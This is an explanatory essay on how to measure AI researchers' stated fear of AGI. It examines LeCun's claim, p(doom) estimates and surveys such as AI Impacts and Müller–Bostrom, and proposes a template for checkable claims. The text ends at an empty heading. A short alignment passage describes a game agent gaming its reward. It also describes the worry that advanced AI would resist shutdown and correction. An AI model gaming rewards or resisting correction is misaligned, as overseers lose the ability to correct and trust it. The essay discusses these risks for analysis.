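# Are leading AI researchers terrified of AGI? How to measure expressed concern about AI risk

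## The dispute over what AI researchers fear

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that future systems could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Others find the idea silly. Nobody can observe these systems yet, so the argument often turns to how worried the researchers themselves are.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the sceptics' view in 2023 when he called it a "simple fact" that people "terrified of AGI are rarely the people who actually build AI models". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In early May, an essayist who signs as jai quoted the remark in *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be...* (2023) and accused LeCun of misrepresenting the field. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.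 Hinton had left Google three days before jai wrote, to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio had endorsed a pause in advanced AI research. jai also cited warnings from the heads or official documents of the three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

LeCun's sentence describes the people who are terrified, but most people who repeat it want to know how many AI builders are terrified. Suppose 10,000 people build AI models and half of them are terrified, while a million terrified people do other work. Builders would then make up about half a percent of terrified people, so LeCun would be right even though half of the builders are terrified.

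The reply does not refute "rarely", because a handful of names such as Hinton and Bengio prove only that some alarmed people are builders. Several of the quotations also show caution more than terror. Anthropic, for instance, had written that making advanced AI safe might be anything from very easy to impossible. jai's essay concluded that serious worry "appears to be the dominant perspective among experts", but in a later video script jai wrote only of "a growing share of experts", which is easier to defend.

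LeCun's disagreement with Hinton is mostly about whether people could control advanced AI. Fortune (2023) reported that at a press event in Paris that June, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" but granted that machines would eventually outsmart people. He thought this was many years off, that the machines would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that engineers would not build a design they found unsafe.

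The question came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that reads like the reverse of LeCun's sentence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that the post had over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic colleague, supported him and gave his own numerical estimate of the risk. Such estimates had circulated among researchers for years, but millions of people were now seeing them for the first time, after a year in which AI systems had become far more autonomous. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning. By 1 October, LeCun was back in the headlines, saying he had "zero concerns" about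 human extinction.

### AGI, alignment and p(doom)

Definitions of AGI vary. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, from May 2023, described it as AI that equals or beats people "at a wide variety of tasks". Matching people at most intellectual work is a higher standard, and someone could reasonably think that AI had met the first but not the second. Superintelligence means a system far better than people at virtually everything.

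Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, illustrates the difficulty with a racing game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting points, assuming that this would teach it to win the race, but it learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished. The worry is that a far more capable system would adopt subgoals that serve almost any task, such as staying switched on or gaining control of its surroundings, and that people who tried to correct it would be obstacles to those subgoals.

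An existential outcome is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. One can happen without the other. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he expected permanent loss of control if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, and that most people "could die" as a result. His forecast is conditional, and the death of most people would fall short of extinction.

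P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential outcome. People often give it without a time limit or a definition of doom. Some circulating figures come from news reports and others from campaigners' collections such as ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, which includes two answers that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave a month apart.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit reported | Source |
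|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Elon Musk, February 2025 | 20% | "annihilation" | none | ControlAI |
| Elon Musk, March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |

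Hinton's and Amodei's estimates may be compatible, even though the two seem to disagree mildly. Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, but many others leave people alive. One person could consistently give a 25% chance to things going really badly and a 10% chance to extinction.

The time limit matters even more. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance in the next ten years and the same chance in each later decade. The chance of surviving all ten decades is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so this person's figure for extinction within the century is about 65%. Someone else might expect nearly all the danger to fall in the first few years after superintelligence arrives, and say 10% for the decade and 12% for the century. Both would give the same answer in an interview that asked only about the next ten years.

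Readers can't convert a ten-year figure into an undated one without knowing how the speaker spreads the risk over time, which speakers rarely explain. They can infer only a one-sided bound, because a longer horizon or a broader outcome can never lower the probability. Hubinger's answer commits him to at least 10% for all time, but how much more is unknown. Taken literally, Musk's two answers would put at least half of the total risk within ten years, but he probably didn't calculate them.

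It also matters which systems the speaker has in mind. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) carried both posts, but the qualification is easily lost when the number is quoted alone. The number also may not come from a calculation. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the odds of a crash.

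### Who cites researchers' fears, and for what

Legislators treat the fear as insider testimony. Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Coxon's work at two leading AI companies gave him standing as a witness when he appeared before the New York City Council on 5 October. According to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), he told the council that on the industry's present course humanity would probably lose control of its AI systems, which could lead to extinction, and he asked the leading companies to slow down.

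Campaigners go further, describing the same statement in progressively stronger terms. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gathered signatures for a single sentence, which called for preventing extinction by AI to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* says the aim is to show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes the coalition of signatories as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* says the signatories warned of a risk "on par with nuclear war". But the sentence they signed ranks priorities, so a person can sign it while thinking extinction by AI much less likely than nuclear war, if they think the stakes are high enough or the work neglected enough.

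Journalists mostly write that "experts warn" and let readers draw the conclusion, although Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts saying that AI could kill us all "very soon". In 2023, The Dispatch asked what to make of such warnings and cited a survey in which 82% of researchers were concerned about highly advanced AI, while the median respondent gave extinction a 5% chance. A researcher can be concerned about AI and still think extinction is unlikely.

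Many sceptics think the fear reveals more about the people who hold it than about AI. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism* (2023), Andrew Ng, himself a prominent AI researcher and teacher, drew much the same distinction as LeCun between "doomsayers" who stoked fear and most of the AI community, which was busy building useful systems. François Chollet, another researcher, compared the believers to an end-of-the-world cult and, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, described people who had stopped saving for retirement. In the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), Sarah Myers West of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, found "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" in the warnings.

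Sceptics also cite expert opinion when it supports their case. In July 2025 Brookings argued that the danger was remote, citing a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. (Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor.) Its confidence that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research now looks wrong, but it appealed to researchers' opinions just as the campaigners do. The security specialists in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* preferred to argue from recorded incidents, which they thought justified tighter oversight but not panic.

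### From words to beliefs, and from beliefs to risk

Critics raise two different objections to researchers who say that AI could kill everyone. Some doubt that the researchers mean it, and read Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Others accept that the researchers are sincere but think they are wrong. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

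Critics who call the warnings marketing question whether what researchers say or do shows what they believe. Others call the researchers deluded, and question whether their beliefs are good evidence of how large the risk is. An argument that the technology is dangerous because researchers are frightened needs both inferences to hold.

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, whereas designing a reliable one takes real expertise. On this view, a builder's confidence deserves more weight than an outsider's alarm. Engineers had decades to test turbojets, but superhuman AI has no finished design. LeCun himself has said that until there is a half-credible one, the debate is about "the sex of angels". If so, the builders' confidence is speculative too. Counting researchers can't settle the matter either, since a hundred researchers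 persuaded by one argument add little to it. The size of the risk depends on the machines, and evidence about them has to come from something other than researchers' state of mind.

Surveys, signatures, resignations and budgets are all indirect evidence of what researchers believe. The explainer *Experts are highly concerned* argues that companies seldom gain by calling their own products dangerous, so the obvious explanation for the lab heads' warnings is that they believe them. This argument has some force, but less for a company that promotes its technology as enormously powerful. Incentives can also affect reassuring statements. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023), which records a public argument involving LeCun, one commenter supposed that LeCun wrote every post with his employer's personnel department in mind. Another pointed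 out that he could have kept quiet if he had felt unable to speak freely.

In the same comments, in spring 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed about what Hinton and Bengio thought. LeCun claimed that neither believed AI would kill us all "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause and had written that nobody could be absolutely certain such tools would never be used catastrophically, and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun replied that the worry was about political, economic and environmental disruption, and doubted that it extended to a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden, uncontrollable leap in machine intelligence. LeCun had known both men for years and Aaronson had their published words, but "not inconceivable" fits a probability of one in a thousand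 about as well as one in five.

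## Fixing the claim: who counts as leading, and what counts as terrified

LeCun and Aaronson could not agree on what two men believed, even though both men had spoken publicly. The claim that "leading AI researchers are terrified of AGI" covers a whole profession. Anyone who wants to check it has to decide which researchers count, how many of them must be terrified, what qualifies as terror, and what outcome they fear. Careful, honest people who decide these differently can report opposite results.

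### Who counts as leading

People were arguing about whose opinion on AI risk should count long before the current systems existed. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015) pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all voiced fears about AI, were not AI researchers. It then quoted an AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought the popular dystopian vision was wrong. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* also names individual researchers and gives their credentials. For David McAllester, who expects machines to design better versions of themselves, it lists his professorship and hundred-odd publications. Such a list shows that some qualified people hold a view, but not how common the view is, because the compiler chooses whom to include.

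The narrowest common definition of a leading researcher is a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. Only three people won, so one change of mind moves the share who are worried by a third. The award went to pioneers of the field, so this definition leaves out nearly everyone who trains today's models. jai widened the definition to include the heads of the three leading laboratories, but a chief executive can lead a laboratory without being a leading researcher, and also speaks for a company.

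Ranking researchers by citations gives a longer list. In 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, and 29 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The group was senior and older than the average academic, as expected from a ranking by lifetime citations, which puts young researchers responsible for recent advances far down the list.

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to three other groups, so their results show how much the choice of group matters. They asked everyone to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

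| Group | Replies | Mean probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly not technical | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence, mostly technical | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI, all published researchers | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

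The highest figure is four times the lowest. The average over all respondents was 18%, but 115 of the 170 replies came from the conference groups, so it mostly reflects the views of people who attend conferences on the theory or the future of AI. The second row counts against LeCun's remark, because most of that group did technical work and were committed to building general AI, yet they gave the worst outcome a higher probability than any other group did. But Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised both of the 2012 events, one of which was about the risks of general AI, so the audience may have been unusually receptive to the idea.

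Large surveys usually define AI researchers as authors at top conferences, because their names are public and there are thousands of them. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) used a looser definition, counting anyone who identified as an AI researcher or had published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI and AAAI), and 98 of the 103 people who completed its first survey qualified. Under this kind of definition, a student with one co-authored paper counts as much as a laboratory's chief scientist, while an engineer who trains commercial models but never publishes may not count at all. Differences in who replies can skew the sample further towards junior researchers. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that she had ignored her invitation to a survey of this kind, and she suspected that junior people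 were more likely to answer because they get less email.

Staff of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, come closest to LeCun's "people who actually build AI models". This definition excludes almost all academics, as well as anyone who resigns from a laboratory. Hinton left the group in May 2023 and Coxon in September 2026, both just as they began to speak freely. A yearly survey of staff could therefore show concern falling because the most concerned had left. It could also overstate concern among researchers in general, since people who believe AGI is near and dangerous may join a laboratory to work on making it safe.

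*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared some of these groups directly. Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning whether catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57, so including or excluding safety researchers would matter much more than choosing between companies and universities. These averages are uncertain, because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, most of them from a single fellowship. Many people also go into safety research because they are already worried, so their answers are weak evidence of how the work affects a person's views.

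A larger project also suggests that employers and disciplines matter less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents a panel that regularly forecasts the course of AI, reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also reports that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier companies did. These forecasts concern AI's development and effects, and people who agree on them can still feel very differently about what they predict.

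Self-selection can affect a poll's result more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median probability for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a near-identical question in 2023. The paper lists other possible reasons for the gap, including a small change in the wording and two years of progress in AI. Still, a campaigner could have polled this audience, described it as "people who follow AI closely", and reported a figure ten times the researchers'.

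### How many, and out of whom

After defining the group, the next step is to choose which proportion to report. As the earlier example of 10,000 builders showed, half of all builders can be terrified even when only a small share of terrified people are builders.

LeCun's sentence would stay true even if every builder were terrified, simply because there are so few of them and so many frightened people elsewhere. In April 2026, 41% of 2,000 people polled for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* agreed that they were afraid of AI, which would be more than 20 million people in the United Kingdom alone. (Being afraid of AI is much weaker and vaguer than being terrified of AGI, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

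If LeCun's point is that knowing how the systems work makes people less afraid, we should compare the rate of fear among builders with the rate among everyone else. Suppose that a population of ten million contains a million terrified people, or 10%, and 1,000 builders. If 500 of the builders are terrified, their rate is 50%, five times the general rate. If only 20 are terrified, their rate is 2%, a fifth of the general rate, which fits his point much better. In both cases the terrified are "rarely" builders. Even a lower rate among builders wouldn't prove that knowledge calms people, because calm people may be more willing to become builders.

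Campaigners' claim that "leading researchers are terrified" is also vague. It includes no number, so three examples can seem to confirm or refute it. A claim about "most" leading researchers requires more than half of a defined group. A claim about "a growing share" requires measurements of the same group on at least two dates, and even then the share may have grown only from 2% to 4%.

### Five kinds of concern

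"Terrified" describes a feeling, but people in this dispute offer evidence of five different things and call all of them fear.

- A probability is a judgement of how likely the bad outcome is.
- A feeling is fear, dread or worry, and it varies in strength and in how often it comes.
- A priority is the rank a person gives the problem among other claims on attention or money.
- A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do, such as pausing the training of larger models.
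- An action is something a person has done with their own time, money or career.

One person can score high on some of these and low on others. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance may still make preventing it their top priority, because 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million. Another who puts the chance at 20% might oppose a national pause because they believe less careful developers abroad would take the lead.

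Field's respondents show how easily the kinds get mixed up. 77% of them agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a problem can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But it means campaigners and sceptics could each accurately quote the figure that suits them.

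Asking researchers what worries them most about AI doesn't show how much they worry about anything else. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the UCL survey put this question to more than 4,000 researchers, and its headline concludes "Our survey suggests not". But someone whose greatest worry is disinformation may also put the chance of extinction at 10% and lose sleep over it.

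### When judged probability and felt fear come apart

Psychologists have good evidence that the first two kinds, probability and feeling, often diverge. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed experiments and clinical work on how people respond to danger. People's considered judgements of a risk depend mostly on how likely and severe the harm is, but their fear also depends on how vividly they can picture the harm, how soon it might come and whether they have experienced anything like it. This is why many people fear flying even though they know crashes are very rare, but feel almost no fear of driving, which is more dangerous.

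Fear also responds weakly to probability. In one group of experiments, participants waited through a countdown to a possible painful electric shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of getting one made no difference unless it was zero. In another experiment, people said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a brief but painful shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

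If AI researchers are like other people in this respect, one who gives extinction a 2% chance may be as frightened as one who says 40%, as long as both can picture it clearly. Someone who says 40% may also feel little fear, because extinction is abstract and nobody has lived through it. But the shocks were immediate, personal and familiar, so it's unclear how far the results apply to a danger that could be decades away.

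Feelings can also change people's probability estimates. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of death from causes such as floods and disease. A researcher's p(doom) could similarly rise during a bad week, even if they had heard no new arguments.

Later work measured perceived likelihood and fear separately. In *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018) asked people how likely they were to get various medical conditions and, separately, "How fearful are you of getting these conditions in the future?" In a preliminary study of 116 people, the correlation between likelihood and fear ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the condition and when people were asked. Even at the top of that range, likelihood accounts for less than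 a third of the variation in fear. Ferrer and colleagues treated a gut sense of vulnerability as a third component. *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception* tested this scheme on British data and found that it fitted poorly, with numerical estimates forming a separate component from more reflective judgements. The two studies divide risk perception into different components, but both separate numerical estimates from fear.

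It is even harder to infer what people will do. In the British study, feelings and reflective judgements about cancer risk predicted whether people intended to change their behaviour, but numerical estimates did not. Nothing robustly predicted whether people actually changed it. Strong fear can even discourage a sensible precaution. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment at a state fair in which films about lung cancer frightened some visitors more than others. The most frightened were less willing to have an X-ray, although they did cut down on smoking. Researchers may therefore stay at a laboratory despite being afraid, or leave because of a calm calculation rather than fear.

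### Terrified of what

Some survey questions about the future of AI don't measure concern about its dangers. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected to an article in which Etzioni claimed, based on a survey, that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. According to them, the survey had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Of the respondents, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean beyond the foreseeable horizon. One of them was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has argued that AI could be an existential risk. Etzioni replied that his article offered unique data, which is true, but the data only show when respondents expected superintelligence to arrive.

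How worried leading researchers appear depends on which outcomes are counted. In Müller and Bostrom's study, 29 highly cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8% and an "on balance bad" result another 13%, for a total of 21%. Dafoe and Russell note that more than half of these authors gave the two outcomes together at least 15%. The same replies therefore support both a calm headline about an 8% risk and an alarming one about most top researchers seeing a substantial chance that AI turns out badly for humanity.

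An assumption in the question can matter just as much. Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that human-level machines would exist. A sceptic who thought there was only a 10% chance of that, but a 50% chance of catastrophe if it happened, would correctly answer 50%, although their overall probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

Vague words hide these differences. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial". Nobody can now tell whether "substantial" meant 5% or 50%, or whether respondents thought a takeover would kill anyone.

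### Ten researchers and five headlines

This example keeps the group and the outcome fixed and varies only the attitude that counts as "terrified". Ten invented researchers answer the same questionnaire about an existential outcome from AI, and the table compares five possible definitions of the word.

| "Terrified" means that the researcher... | Kind of concern | Number | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
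| wants more safety research | priority | 8 | 80% |
| gives an existential outcome at least 10% | probability | 5 | 50% |
| gives an existential outcome at least 25% | probability | 3 | 30% |
| reports frequent fear | feeling | 2 | 20% |
| has changed jobs because of the risk | action | 1 | 10% |

The headline figure can range from 80% to 10% without anyone lying. The exact wording of a threshold matters because people often answer in round numbers. If two of the researchers answered exactly 10%, changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" would lower the second figure from 50% to 30%.

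The totals also don't show which researchers are counted in more than one row. The two who report frequent fear might both be among the five who give an existential outcome less than 10%. A writer who counts anyone showing at least one of these signs will get between 80% and 100%, while a writer who requires all of them will get between 0% and 10%. Only the row about frequent fear comes close to the ordinary meaning of "terrified".

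### A template for a checkable claim

Someone who chooses a definition after seeing the table can pick whichever row suits their argument, perhaps without noticing. Choosing afterwards is tempting even for people with no position to defend. For IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard* (2023), Eliza Strickland and Glenn Zorpette read the public statements of 22 prominent figures in AI and used their "best judgment" to assign each a yes, no or maybe on questions including the risk of civilisational havoc. They were open about the method and invited corrections. But they set no rule for how much worry turns a "maybe" into a "yes", so other editors could read the same statements and publish a different scorecard.

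The remedy is to write the claim down in full, with its thresholds, before looking at the data. One form that works is:

> As of [date], at least [share] of [group, drawn from a named list] [would give a specific answer when asked about, or have taken a specific action over] [outcome, with its time limit and any assumption]. The claim fails if [result].

Filled in for probability, it might read:

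> On 1 March 2027, at least half of the people with two or more papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in the previous three years would answer 10% or higher when asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control, by 2100. The claim fails if fewer than half of those who reply answer 10% or higher.

The last sentence settles the claim only for the people who replied. Because the claim covers everyone on the list, the result should always be reported with the response rate. Testing for terror requires replacing the question about probability with one about feeling, such as how often in the past month the person felt afraid of what AGI might do. "Often" should be set in advance as the lowest answer that counts as terrified.

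LeCun's remark can be made checkable in the same way. The claim would be that, on a given date, the share who would answer "often" or above is smaller among research staff at the frontier laboratories than among AI researchers elsewhere.

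## Asking for probabilities

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to the template above. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it took names from published lists, asked for a number, and described the outcome in nearly the same words. The surveys are the source of many of the figures quoted for how likely "AI researchers" think extinction is.

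AI Impacts defines a researcher as someone who has recently published at a leading venue. It sent its 2016 survey to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 (21%) responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 survey used the same two conferences and drew 738 responses. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, contacted about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses.

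*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two, so the longer list doesn't seem to have changed the results much by itself. Seniority also made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. So even if Melanie Mitchell is right that junior researchers are more likely to answer, that wouldn't change the estimates much.

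### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

Respondents in 2023 were asked about the subject twice. In the first question, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had done. Near the end of the survey, each person got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

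| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment (the general question) | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
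| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Each respondent got one of the last three questions, chosen at random. The three groups should hold the same views, apart from chance differences, so any larger gap between their answers must come from the wording. Although 95% of respondents answered one of the three, the design led some readers to think that most had skipped the extinction questions.

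Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to something about as bad as extinction. (The 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues gives the range as 37.8% to 51.4%.) In one place the published paper describes the higher figures as the share who gave "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because the median answer was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of people had answered above 10%.

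Fewer people gave 10% or more when the question stopped at 100 years, as they should. But losing control of AI systems got a higher median than AI advances in general, even though it is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all of them together. This may be partly luck, since with groups of this size a gap like the one between 47% and 51% would turn up by chance roughly one time in ten. Psychologists have also long known that naming a specific cause can make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

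The gap between the first two rows is larger, and the same people answered both questions. The mean fell from 16.2% on the general question to 9% on the one that assumed the machines exist, although that assumption ought to raise the probability of catastrophe. The format may explain the drop, because respondents who have to fill in five boxes see the good outcomes while deciding on the bad one, and may give it a lower probability than they would if asked about it alone.

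In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 results "full of contradictions". A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay suggested that the answers would be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good. He then realised that he had misread which questions Mowshowitz was comparing. The reader attributed some of the difference to the 100-year limit, although he found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

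Framing effects are much larger when researchers predict dates. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines being able to do every human occupation by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent. The question format also mattered. When respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, their answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, but when others gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied 34 years.

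Even specialists can confuse the wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as machines that do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That is close to Müller and Bostrom's definition and much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply.

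### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, while nobody could answer below 0%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 75%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.3%, and the two highest answers account for more than three quarters of it. If the researcher who answered 75% had answered 25% instead, the mean would fall to 11.3% and the median would still be 5%.

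The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean suits someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust and wants to give them all equal weight. But a mean of 16% doesn't imply that most researchers would say about 16%. In the example, eight of the ten gave a lower number. Reporters also confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gave 5% as the "mean prediction" when it was the median.

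In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, so neither number shows that most researchers are pessimists. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A large group of researchers are both optimistic and worried about extinction, though much of the public argument treats the two as opposites.

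### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the final count and calls the survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey was much larger.

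Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Of the 1,489 answers across all three wordings, 51% were probabilities of at least 10%, and 26% were probabilities of at least 25%. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and number of answers, and rounds the mean to 18%.

Researchers' estimates of the risk rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People like round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. Across the three wordings, the share who did so rose from about 47% to 51%. The mean on the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mix of respondents may also have changed, since the response rate fell by a third.

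Answers can also shift without changing the median. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% both times. ChatGPT appeared during this period and two letters warning about AI were widely publicised, so the drop doesn't fit the assumption that such events make researchers more worried.

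The 2024 results were more than 18 months old when they came out. They are also weak evidence of what LeCun's "people who actually build AI models" think. Portfolio reports that staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

### How disempowerment drops out

The question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two outcomes. A researcher who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose control should answer 10%. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and the other outcome at zero should give the same answer. AI Impacts can't tell from that number which outcome either researcher considers more likely.

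News reports usually mention extinction but omit disempowerment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* (2024), for example, began by saying that "leading AI scientists" saw a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and "wipe out humanity". It called the respondents leading scientists, although they qualified by having a recent paper. It also linked the 5% to loss of control, although the question that mentioned loss of control had a median of 10%.

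AI Impacts is partly to blame. Grace and colleagues discuss the three questions under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and mention the other outcome only in the text. Portfolio is more careful and states that the question was broader than extinction.

Time limits can also change when an estimate is repeated. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), which criticises people for taking such numbers too seriously, quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as a chance of more than 10% that AI destroys us by 2030. This shortens the period from ten years to about four, making the estimate considerably more alarming.

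### The 90% who did not answer

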